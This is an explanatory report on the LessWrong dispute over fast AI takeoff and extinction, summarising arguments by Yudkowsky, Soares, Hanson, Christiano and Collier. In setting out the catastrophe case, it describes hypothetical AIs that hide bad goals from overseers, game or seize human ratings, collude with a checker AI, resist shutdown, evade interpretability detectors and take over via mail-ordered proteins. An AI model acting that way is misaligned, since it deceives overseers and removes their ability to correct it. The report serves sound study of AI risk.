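# The argument for sudden AI catastrophe on LessWrong: its published answers and the most common objections

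## What the argument for sudden AI catastrophe claims, and what answering it would mean

The argument for sudden AI catastrophe holds that artificial intelligence could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours or months, and that the resulting system would kill everyone. In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, has defended versions of the argument since 2008, and Nate Soares later joined him. Many of their most persistent critics also fear superintelligence but disagree with them about how it would arrive.

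Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a superintelligence. He soon came to see that project as dangerous and turned the institute towards preventing harm. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013, and Soares is now its president. From 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on the group blog Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 Yudkowsky split off his own posts to start LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI, and the hub of what its members call the rationalist community. Several other sites share its writers: the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their developers intend); the Effective Altruism Forum; and Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten (formerly Slate Star Codex).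 People often post the same essay on two of these sites and argue about it in the comments, so a claim and its rebuttals may appear on the same page.

A handful of texts mark the course of the dispute:

- Late 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate on Overcoming Bias whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* belongs to this exchange.
- June 2011: the two argue the matter again in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, LessWrong's index page for the dispute.
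- 2013: MIRI publishes the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). It includes a technical report, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.
- 2018: Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes the case for gradual change in *Takeoff Speeds*.
- Late 2021: Christiano and Yudkowsky debate at length on a chat server. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the result for a wider readership a few months later.
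- 2022: Yudkowsky posts *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect failure. Soares argues that an AI's abilities will at some point generalise widely while its alignment does not, a change he calls the sharp left turn.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the critical reviews is one by Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, who is herself a rationalist and worried about superintelligence.

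### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and discontinuity

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The definition in LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* also requires that the system end up capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. The simpler definition is safer because LessWrong's includes one of the argument's conclusions in the definition of its first step.

A fast takeoff lasts hours to months and comes with little warning in the wider economy. Writers differ on the exact length. Yudkowsky spoke in 2008 of weeks or hours, and a later critical post, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, describes his view as days or hours. Alexander puts Yudkowsky's range at a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. Writers use the word "slow" even less consistently. On LessWrong, a soft takeoff takes years or decades. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if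 weaker AI has already transformed the world before superintelligence arrives. His proposed test is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even his "slow" takeoff, which is better called "gradual", would be an unprecedented upheaval.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, the research yields better AI, and so on. Its nickname is "foom", after the sound. Yudkowsky traces the idea to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good. *Hard Takeoff* illustrates the effect of feedback with a bond. An investor who puts in a fixed sum and spends the interest collects returns in proportion to time, y = mt. If the investor reinvests the interest, the rate of growth depends on the amount already there:

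dy/dt = my, with the solution y = e^(mt).

Yudkowsky did not claim that AI would follow this particular curve. He thought that when a whole chain of such processes feeds back into itself, it will either peter out or run away, and that moderate growth would take an unlikely coincidence. One reader objected in the comments that m can take any value, which is true of the equation. With m at 0.03 per year, y doubles in about 23 years; with m at 0.03 per hour, it doubles in about a day. Someone who accepts the mechanism of an intelligence explosion therefore still has to say how fast it runs.

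A discontinuity is a jump in ability far above the earlier trend. One way to measure it is to count how many years of progress at the old rate it equals. Feedback can produce a jump, but so can other things. *Hard Takeoff* describes a slowly improving AI that breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet and suddenly has thousands of times more hardware. Yudkowsky says this is hardly a case of self-improvement. A discontinuity also doesn't have to lead to a takeoff. Alexander counts AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a real jump over earlier Go engines, but the wider world went on much as before.

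### How a smooth curve can be very fast

Continuous AI progress could still be too fast to manage, though people in this debate often assume otherwise. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can advance steadily for years while it remains too small a part of the economy for anyone to notice it in the output figures. A commenter on the post gave a numerical example. Suppose that AI can do any work that humans do, that its output triples every year, and, for simplicity, that human output stays fixed at 1.

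| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth of the total in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

AI output grows by the same rule in every row, so there is no discontinuity. Yet an economist would see little out of the ordinary for the first two years, and three years later the economy is doubling annually. Total output roughly doubles over the first four years, and more than doubles with a little ordinary human growth added, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, though only just. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, its curve would be equally smooth, but total output would have grown by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling. That takeoff would be fast by the same test.

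If the first column is read as months, the curve keeps its shape, but AI goes from one per cent of human output to three times human output in five months. That takeoff is fast but not discontinuous. In a discontinuous takeoff, AI output would leave the curve, for example by going from 0.04 to 1.00 in a single step, which is three steps' worth of progress.

The table also doesn't show who owns the AI. Its output could come from one machine in one building or from ten thousand competing firms. Yudkowsky called the first possibility "local" in the 2008 debate, and his 2013 report has a section on local versus distributed intelligence explosions. The comments under his post *What I Think If Not Why* discuss how locality relates to speed. Hanson remarked that if a foom took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Someone replied that the foom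 could still be local, since people have kept projects secret for two years before. Another commenter thought that a longer foom makes a second one more likely to start elsewhere, however good the security. So a slow climb makes a single winner less likely but still possible, and a fast climb could in principle happen in many places at once.

### The five claims

The argument consists of five claims. Its defenders do not use the names used here, and short versions of the argument tend to state several claims together.

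*Speed* is the claim that takeoff lasts hours to months. In 2008 Yudkowsky based this claim mainly on the intelligence explosion. He has since allowed that abilities could grow quickly well before any self-improvement loop begins.

*Concentration* is the claim that one AI gets so far ahead that no other AI can monitor or restrain it. Collier contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by other forecasters in which several competing AIs become more capable and more power-seeking over years, and people have many chances to catch them at it.

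The *goals* claim concerns what the leading system would try to achieve, and it does not require malice. In Collier's summary of the MIRI position, the values that developers try to instil end up distorted beyond recognition after takeoff, and keeping humans alive is not the most efficient way to serve the values that remain. This is a stronger claim than misalignment, which means only that the AI's goals differ from those its developers intended. A misaligned AI might still leave people alive because it found them useful, wanted to trade with them, or did not care enough to remove them. The 2025 book considers and rejects each of these possibilities.

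*Overpowering* is the claim that the system could defeat humanity as a whole, including its armies and governments, if it tried.

Finally, *single try* is the claim that people cannot correct their errors, because the first serious failure kills them. The 2025 book says, "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned.

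Some of the five claims could be false even if the others are true. A group of AIs with bad goals might still overpower humanity over ten years, even without speed and concentration. If the goals claim is false, a very fast takeoff would be alarming but not fatal. Collier reports that people who work on AI safety still widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree about whether this means extinction and, above all, about whether a single AI will get far ahead of everyone else. If she is right, the community disagrees much more about the speed, concentration and single-try claims than about the overpowering claim.

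How the single-try claim depends on the others is a crux, meaning that people who changed their minds about it would also change their conclusions. Collier argues that the claim needs a radical break between present systems and the dangerous ones. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, researchers can study and learn from weaker systems, and humanity has more than one shot. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. His position is at least coherent, because even if progress is perfectly smooth, there is some first moment at which an AI could win, and lessons from weaker systems might not carry over to it. Whether they would is an empirical question that neither side can settle by defining takeoff more carefully.

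### What would count as an answer

Someone who asks whether the argument "has been answered" may be asking any of three things.

The weakest standard for calling the argument answered is that someone has published a reply. The argument met that standard in 2008, because its best-known early statement was one half of a debate. A published reply shows that someone has engaged with Yudkowsky, but not whether the reply is any good or whether he has responded to it. One of Collier's complaints about the 2025 book is that the objections discussed in its chapter on AI goals were all available in 2008.

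A more demanding reader wants to know whether anyone has shown that a premise is false, or at least that it lacks support. Yudkowsky has long cited the step from chimpanzees to humans as evidence that intelligence can jump. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness at every stage. Alexander was persuaded that the analogy deserves little weight. If he is right, the premise about speed loses one of its supports but may still be true. Showing that it is false is harder, because it concerns a future event, and a smooth record so far can only make a sudden takeoff less likely. Specific forecasts are easier to check. Collier recalls Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and observes that it has spent a good while there. On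 her reading the prediction failed, but how much that weakens the argument depends on how much of the argument relied on it.

The remaining question is whether Yudkowsky and Soares, or most of the community around them, have given up the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly had not in 2025. Yudkowsky has conceded some points, including that he was too sceptical of neural networks, the trained systems that today's AI runs on, but he and Soares did not change their conclusion. Collier writes that most researchers in the field are much less convinced than MIRI of an uncontrollable explosion that leaves one AI on top. This is an informed observer's impression, not a poll result. Researchers who are less convinced may also still be quite worried. Alexander reports that Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual takeoff, still put the chance of a fast one at about a third. A shift in opinion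 does not by itself show that anyone lost the argument, because the field has grown enormously since 2008 and many of the people now in it never held the MIRI view.

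## The case that superhuman AI would arrive suddenly and kill everyone

The writings that make the case for sudden catastrophe span almost two decades, and their emphasis has changed. In 2008 Yudkowsky mostly argued about speed. His 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, which he called a poorly organised list of "individual rants", has dozens of entries. Most explain why people would fail to control AI, and only a few concern how quickly it would improve. In April 2023 Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted ten reasons for readers who wanted the basics rather than the open technical problems. The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares is for the general public. According to Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, it is mostly about why an AI would end up with goals that nobody intended.

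### Why AI would improve so fast

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from his 2008 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky defined foom by its result as well as its duration. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things molecule by molecule. A clever program that could only talk would not count. Yudkowsky said most critics objected to the "fast" part of the claim, while Hanson objected to the "local" part, that a single AI would do all this.

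Yudkowsky's main evidence came from biology. The human brain is about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, but the brain's overall architecture is much like a chimpanzee's. The last evolutionary changes leading to humans look small anatomically, yet they separate animals that use sticks from animals that build rockets. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* also did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, though each step should have taken far longer than the one before if better brains had become steadily harder to find. He concluded that evolution, a blind search under roughly constant pressure, had met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence.

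Hanson asked in the comments whether anyone had published such a finding. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had, but thought a weak claim was enough for his purpose: human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and turning chimpanzee brains into human ones took nothing like a thousand times as much selection as producing chimpanzee brains. Hanson answered that the factor of four was far from enough to show this, and that he preferred models that hundreds of researchers had already tested to ones Yudkowsky had just made up. Yudkowsky then asked which tested model could predict how computer chips would have progressed if computers had been able to do the work of human researchers from 1970 on. Later, when he announced his 2013 report on LessWrong, Yudkowsky suggested that hominid brains grew because extra brain tissue had become more useful, presumably because of better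 wiring. On that reading, better "software" made extra "hardware" more useful, and an AI in the same position could rent more computers.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky wrote that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold beyond which a few last changes make a mind vastly more powerful. He acknowledged that the two species separated long enough ago for many adaptations to pile up, and that the comparison might not apply to AI that programmers build.

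Yudkowsky's other argument for speed is that an AI could improve the machinery it thinks with. Humans have added to their knowledge and found better ways to acquire it, but always with the same neural circuitry. Suppose programmers ask an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories, which it can treat as an ordinary programming job, like writing a chess program. If it happens to store its own memories the old way, it can install the new method in itself and start the next job with a slightly better mind. Yudkowsky thought this different in kind from inventing farming or science, which supported more thinkers without changing how any of them thought. Hanson saw less of a difference, since better transport also allows a more specialised economy, which in turn improves transport, and most such loops do not lead to explosive growth.

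In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the disagreement as a question of how much more thinking ability an AI gains when it applies its thinking ability to improving itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod drawn out of the reactor in small steps until k reached 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The rise was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. If k had been 1.0006 for the neutrons released immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this beforehand because he understood uranium,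 but nobody has comparable knowledge of how hard it is to improve a mind.

For AI, a k well below 1 produces what Yudkowsky calls a fizzle. Each further gain in ability requires exponentially more computing, so an AI that invests work w gets back only about log(w), and reinvesting that adds almost nothing. Engineers might then build a machine as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it wasn't worth the money. A k slightly above 1 produces a "combustion", a scenario Yudkowsky attributes roughly to Hanson. AIs take over more and more of the world's mental work, and growth speeds up gradually until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. An explosion requires k far above 1. The first AI to get sustained returns rewrites its own software, or buys or steals vastly more computing power, and doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory. By the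 time these gains run out, it can design molecular machinery.

Yudkowsky thought the explosion was more likely. He argued that all the growth in human history took place while nobody could invest the proceeds in bigger or faster brains, so growth should be much steeper once that is possible. He argued for a large k in the report but did not measure it. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem and asked for models that historical data could refute.

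Spare hardware could also speed up AI progress. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas *Hard Takeoff* describes a scenario in which a successful AI spreads to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second, while the processors of 2008 already ran at two billion cycles a second. If people have fast computers and just don't know how to make them think, whoever finds out how will immediately make high-quality thought run at computer speed.

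Yudkowsky also used these clock speeds in an argument that doesn't depend on biology. A 2 GHz processor goes through about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. *What I Think If Not Why* calls this range a narrow window, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why a self-improving program should land in it. The program would improve either so slowly that people called it stalled or so fast that they couldn't keep up. A commenter named Phil objected that the process starts inside the window, because human programmers do all the work until the AI is already very capable and people must keep building its parts after that. This is a good objection, and Yudkowsky then has to say what would push the process out of the window. His candidate is the moment when an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

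Soares's version of the argument doesn't require a sudden jump within any one system. In a conversation that Bensinger published soon after Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*, Soares complained that people usually use the word "discontinuity" to describe misreadings of his view. He said that different teams build AI in different ways, and that each system improves along its own curve as it is built and trained. Some of these curves will be very steep early on, as Google's search engine's was between not working and working a little. AlphaZero's designers rebuilt the architecture of its predecessor, AlphaGo, and the new system improved much more steeply, though without any great jump during training. Soares expects some future system to surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon, shortly after it first runs.

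Soares therefore thinks the disagreement is about whether most of the improvement in early AGI will come from old systems moving up their curves or from new systems starting on steeper ones. Katja Grace, who had also written on takeoff speed, replied that a new system far better than its predecessor was what she meant by a discontinuity. If she is right, Soares corrected a misunderstanding but still forecast a discontinuity. People can check that forecast, since it implies that a new design should occasionally far outperform the best older one.

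Bensinger's first reason is related. He expects AI that can do science and engineering at a human level to surpass human scientists immediately or very soon. Our ancestors were not selected for skill at physics, and human working memory holds only a few items, so human scientists are unlikely to be near the limit of scientific ability. Programs also run faster on better hardware, and training a modern AI takes far more computing than running it, so the machines that trained one system could run many copies. He says any one of these advantages might be enough, whereas AI would stay at human level for long only if all of them failed. This is a persuasive argument that AI will surpass humans but a weaker one that it will do so soon, because the advantages could all be real and still take years to exploit.

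### Why one AI, or several, would leave humanity out

Concentration partly follows from speed, because if progress is fast enough, a developer a few months behind cannot catch up. Yudkowsky also had separate reasons to expect it. *What I Think If Not Why* holds that a well-designed mind would need much less data and computation than a human one, so it could learn what it needed from a small group of programmers and later a large store of online text, without drawing on the whole world economy. He also doubted that many small minds add up to a large one. He wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that four chimpanzees do not make a human, and that a thousand scientists who read one another's papers cannot match a single scientist who remembers all the papers.

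*AGI Ruin* makes the concentration claim less important. Yudkowsky supposes that there are twenty superintelligences with different goals and argues that they would cooperate with one another and exclude humanity, so a balance of power among them would protect them and not humans. They could read one another's code to tell which promises to believe, which humans could not do. He applies this to having one AI check another's designs. If both had goals of their own, the designing AI could offer the checker a share of everything they would gain, and the checker would approve the design.

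### Why its goals would be wrong

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that whether a fast takeoff turned out well would depend strictly on the AI's goals. So defenders of the case also have to explain why they expect bad goals, and they point to the way developers train AI.

Developers train a neural network by scoring its outputs with a formula called a loss function and adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve the scores. Because the scores depend only on the outputs, networks with quite different internal workings can earn the same score. A system might behave well because it cares about its users, or because it has some unrelated goal and has worked out that good behaviour keeps it running. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody has a general method for putting a particular goal into a network, or for checking that it is there.

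The scores themselves can also reward the wrong behavior. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, a shorter guide to the list, gives the example of a cleaning robot whose task is to see no mess in the room, which it can achieve by closing its eye. Human ratings have a subtler fault, because raters make predictable mistakes. A system that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would also learn the mistakes, and a powerful one that pursued high ratings would look for situations in which people rate wrongly. It could also seize control of the ratings.

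Yudkowsky's main evidence is again human evolution. For a very long time, natural selection favoured human ancestors only for how many copies of their genes they passed on. Humans came to want food, sex, status and company, which used to lead to descendants, but not to maximise copies of their genes, and many now use contraception. Yudkowsky describes this as the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced a general intelligence, and that intelligence did not adopt the process's goal. Critics dispute how closely training resembles evolution, but the analogy does show that intense selection for a simple target can produce a mind that cares about other things.

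The 2025 book illustrates the analogy with an imaginary chatbot named Mink, which its makers train to keep users chatting. Alexander retells the example in his Astral Codex Ten review. In the simplest version, which Yudkowsky and Soares call unrealistically simple, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat happily forever. They then add complications one at a time. Mink might prefer artificial chat partners, as some people prefer cartoon characters to real lovers, in which case it would have no use for humans and would kill them. It might find certain nonsense strings more rewarding than any conversation, much as opioids act on people. Or it might come to like angry partners, for reasons no one could have predicted. While Mink was still weak, it would tell its makers that it wanted good conversations with humans, and it might not know that this was false.

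Soares's sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities generalise but its alignment does not, adds a claim about timing. He compares it with human intelligence, which turned out to work for physics although natural selection had never trained anyone in it. Such a turn could happen without any self-improvement. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explains the difference by arguing that events correct false beliefs but not goals. Someone with a false belief makes wrong predictions and can learn from the errors, which pushes every learner towards the same accurate picture of the world. Two systems can agree about every fact and still have opposite goals, and nothing in the world will show either of them to be mistaken. He also thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training can find by chance, and that alignment has none.

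He reads human history as an example of the same lag. By his rough dating, modern human culture took off 50,000 years ago and people invented farming about 40,000 years later, but even farming did not break the link between what people wanted and how many descendants they left. That link broke later, in a short burst that produced contraception and much other technology. If AI follows that pattern, its developers can infer little about what comes next from a long record of good behaviour.

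Developers might settle for a less ambitious goal and build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, a property alignment researchers call corrigibility. MIRI tried and failed to write a formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without trying to cause it. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty is deep because nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, since it can achieve little once it stops. He compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system arithmetic until it learns the general rules, then training it to accept, as an exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may keep to the exception on problems like those in its training set but abandon it on new ones.

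Bensinger uses a thought experiment to explain why an AI with odd goals would kill people. If someone randomly chose one of all the possible plans for achieving something far beyond present technology, such as a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain, and carried it out, he thinks it would almost certainly kill everybody. Ambitious plans succeed more often if they also gather resources and remove threats, whatever their goal, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. People need land, air and food that the plan could use for something else, and they might build a rival AI. The AI needn't be conscious or hate anyone, because the danger comes from the plan.

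A plan drawn at random is very different from one that a committee of decent engineers would write, so Bensinger's argument depends on his claim that present methods produce AI more like the random draw. He applies this claim even to systems that learn by imitating human text, because something can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model does not resemble a cloud. Someone who thinks that training on human writing passes on a good deal of human motivation will reject this claim but can still accept what he says about random plans.

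### Why humanity would lose, with no second attempt

In Yudkowsky's usual account of how an AI could win, the AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and persuades or bribes someone to mix what arrives. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds better machinery. Eventually, microscopic devices spread through the atmosphere into people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and says a real one would probably think of something better. Sceptics used to ask how an AI could work out the shapes that proteins fold into, but he notes that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program.

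Yudkowsky cares less about the specific story than about the general point that a much smarter opponent can use facts its victims don't know. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air came out, because the design relies on physics that nobody had yet discovered. He thinks people understand their own minds so poorly that a superintelligence could find equally baffling ways to manipulate them. *Surprised by Brains*, one of his contributions to the 2008 debate, makes the point through an imaginary conversation set before humans existed. A sceptic asks how brains could ever build complex machinery when only cells have the equipment to make proteins. The believer can say only that brains will think of a way, and the sceptic accuses him of treating them as magic. The sceptic was wrong about brains, but his complaint is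 reasonable, since anyone could dismiss any practical obstacle this way without explaining how it would be overcome.

The early objection that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory has mostly lost its force. Yudkowsky and Soares devote part of their book to ways an AI could get around such precautions. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the only reasonable response now is to laugh, given how eagerly investors would fund automated factories.

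*AGI Ruin* attributes most of the danger to the need to succeed on the first try. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a lot from systems too weak to kill them, but he doubts that they will learn the most important lessons in time. An AI does not face the decision whether to overthrow its makers until it could actually do so, and tests that imitate that situation may teach it only how to behave in tests. If developers train against a detector that looks inside the network for bad intentions, they remove some of those intentions but also favour the ones the detector misses. If the detector flags a system, they learn that the system is dangerous but not how to build a safe one.

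Yudkowsky argues that a developer who declined to build anything that strong would not stop the others. He supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be, as hardware spreads and methods improve. Somebody would have to carry out what he calls a pivotal act, which would prevent all of them from building a dangerous AI. His example, which he says he does not recommend, is to burn every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train AI. An AI that could do that could also kill everyone. He sees no weaker act that would be enough, because if a harmless system could make the world safe, people could probably do it already. So in his view, a developer who wants to protect the world has to run a system that is lethal if misaligned, and has to align it correctly the first time.

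He would accept an AI that did the job with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem can be solved. He guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a safe superintelligence in six months, because the methods that work are probably simple. Researchers normally find such methods by trying things that fail, but here he expects the first serious failure to kill everyone, so nobody could try again.

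In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should ban all research on making AI more capable until the prospects look much better. They also include a fictional account of how an AI called Sable might cause the disaster, but only as an example.

### How much of this depends on speed

Yudkowsky has said since 2008 that his core argument doesn't require the fastest kind of takeoff. In *What I Think If Not Why*, he says a foom that took two years instead of one week would be enough. This is a real but limited concession, since most governments take longer than two years to pass and enforce a major law. *AGI Ruin* relies on speed even less. Yudkowsky says there that fast gains "seem likely" and would make things worse by breaking many safeguards at about the same time, but he thinks the single-try claim holds even if AI capabilities rise very gradually.

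Dropping the claim that AI will improve rapidly opens the argument to Collier's objection that people can learn from weaker systems. If AI improves in small steps over ten years, each system closely resembles the one before it. For the catastrophe to happen, alignment must either break within one of those small steps or have been broken for years while the AIs hid this from people who were looking for it. Yudkowsky supports both possibilities with his arguments about goals, so the case then depends on those arguments instead of on speed.

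How likely this scenario seems also depends on which outcome a person treats as the default. Jack Rabuck, whom Bensinger quotes, noticed this while listening to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interview Yudkowsky. Patel assumed that many things had to happen before extinction, any of which might not, while Yudkowsky thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. This explains why Yudkowsky is willing to predict extinction without predicting how it would happen. It doesn't settle who is right, because an AI might have many ways to kill everyone and still not want to use any of them.

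Alexander takes a middle position in his Astral Codex Ten review. He grants that it is reasonable to object to the number of assumptions, each of which might fail or take a very long time to come true. But he thinks it is hard to assign probabilities that leave less than a 5 to 10 per cent chance of the full nightmare in the next decade. He puts the chance of AI catastrophe below 25 per cent and guesses that MIRI puts it between 95 and 99. Moving from his estimate to MIRI's requires near certainty about the AI's goals, and the evidence for that claim consists of one historical case and an argument about how training works.

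## The reply that AI will transform the world gradually first

Hanson and Christiano both reject the claim that AI will advance suddenly. They expect many organisations to improve AI step by step, so that people see the results years before any system could defeat humanity. Yudkowsky argued with Hanson at length in 2008, but took more than three years to reply in detail to Christiano.

### Hanson's many small innovations

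Hanson expected AI to arrive much as industry did. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander illustrates this with the sequence from gears to steam engines to railways. Each invention helped people make the next, and after some decades they lived in a different world, although nobody could name the moment when industrialisation happened. The motion for the live debate in 2011, recorded in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson argued against it.

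In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post about the live debate, he wrote that superintelligences will owe their abilities mainly to vast knowledge and computing power, and comparatively little to new architecture, meaning the general design of the system. He cited Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig's point that masses of data beat elegant theories. He therefore thought it very unlikely that one team could find a design idea good enough to take its AI from tiny to ruling the world in a few weeks.

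In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, Hanson added that intelligence is mostly a large collection of tools, none of them fully general. He said that academics like to reduce a subject to a few principles, but organisms and industries improve through many small changes. He similarly took the research on human uniqueness to show that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain.

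One reader of *Debating Yudkowsky* asked how many insights a week the first superhuman AI researcher would produce compared with the best human. The question matters because a thousand small insights can add up to a sudden change if they all come in the same month. Hanson's account is also a weaker argument against a single winner than it seems, since a rich enough company can buy both data and computing power.

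By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had refuted Hanson. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online debate, he pointed to GPT-3, a language model that could do many kinds of task with one network. Nobody would have expected this from Hanson's picture of specialised tools. Yudkowsky was right about specialisation, but GPT-3 also owed its abilities to enormous amounts of text and computing, as Hanson would have predicted. Hanson had also expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, and Alexander thinks Hanson's position has become less relevant because machine learning has progressed faster.

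### Christiano's test and his main argument

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) shifted the dispute from superintelligence to the years before it, when he believed weaker AI would transform the world. People who expected a fast takeoff seemed to him to imagine a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. The difference matters for planning because a gradual takeoff would let people test slightly weaker systems and involve governments, though no single actor would control the outcome. In a fast takeoff, any research needed for safety would have to be done beforehand, and whoever built the first AGI would decide a great deal.

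Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output that doubles every 25 years grows by about 3 per cent a year, while a four-year doubling means about 19 per cent a year and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. Christiano also expects output to double in eight years, or grow by about 9 per cent a year, before it doubles in two, or grows by about 41 per cent a year. He thinks AI capable of producing 50 per cent annual growth will come years before AI capable of producing 100 per cent, not months or decades before. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs of decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. Many of Christiano's slow takeoffs would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

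Christiano's main argument has two premises. The first is that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will build a somewhat worse AGI first. The second is that this AGI would still change the world almost as much. He thought this pattern had held very well in the past, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Hardly anyone in the debate denies the first premise, so most of the dispute is about the second. A steam engine with nine-tenths of the power is nearly as useful, but some technologies don't work at all below a threshold, such as an aeroplane without enough lift to take off.

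Christiano argued that competition would fill in the steps between present AI and superintelligence. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half as much for an AI that would only transform the world, and to collect enormous profits in the meantime. Similarly, a rival could have spent less at an earlier date to gain a large military advantage and used it to seize the leader's assets.

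### His answers on chimpanzees, missing insights and self-improvement

Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. He answered that evolution did not select for science or technology. His general rule was that whatever a process selects for changes smoothly, while everything else can change abruptly. He gave two reasons why evolution did not select for a skill that turned out to be so valuable. Evolution does not favor traits that help only an animal's remote descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain almost nothing by passing on what they know, even if their group gains a lot.

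Alexander compares evolution to a company that improves its products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. An AI company seeking profits would not overlook such an easy improvement for long.

Another argument for fast takeoff is that general intelligence depends on some missing insight, a "secret sauce" without which an AI achieves little. Christiano saw no reason to expect this of AGI in particular, since few technologies have worked that way and past AI applications have depended relatively little on key insights. One special case is what he called universality, the ability to keep learning to any level of skill, given enough time. He argued that if universality is very useful, developers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it, so they will get it early, while the systems are still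 weak. He thought that people could already build a universal AI in 2018, but that it would be too slow to be worth the trouble.

He argued that his general principle also applies to self-improvement, so AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. He expected the feedback loop to speed up growth, perhaps enormously, but saw no reason for a sudden jump when the loop begins.

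### The first counter-replies

MIRI first responded in 2018, when Bensinger posted short remarks by Soares and Yudkowsky on this essay and on Katja Grace's work on the same subject. Soares contributed the point about new systems starting on steeper curves. Yudkowsky praised Grace for raising the level of the debate, but said that many steps needed more detail. He did not see how "evolution wasn't selecting for science" answered the observation that hominids became good at science very quickly. He also found it hard to tell whether people were using average rates of technological progress to estimate how much improvement a given effort produces, or just classing AI with ordinary technologies and demanding strong evidence from anyone who thought it was different. He hoped to write more soon.

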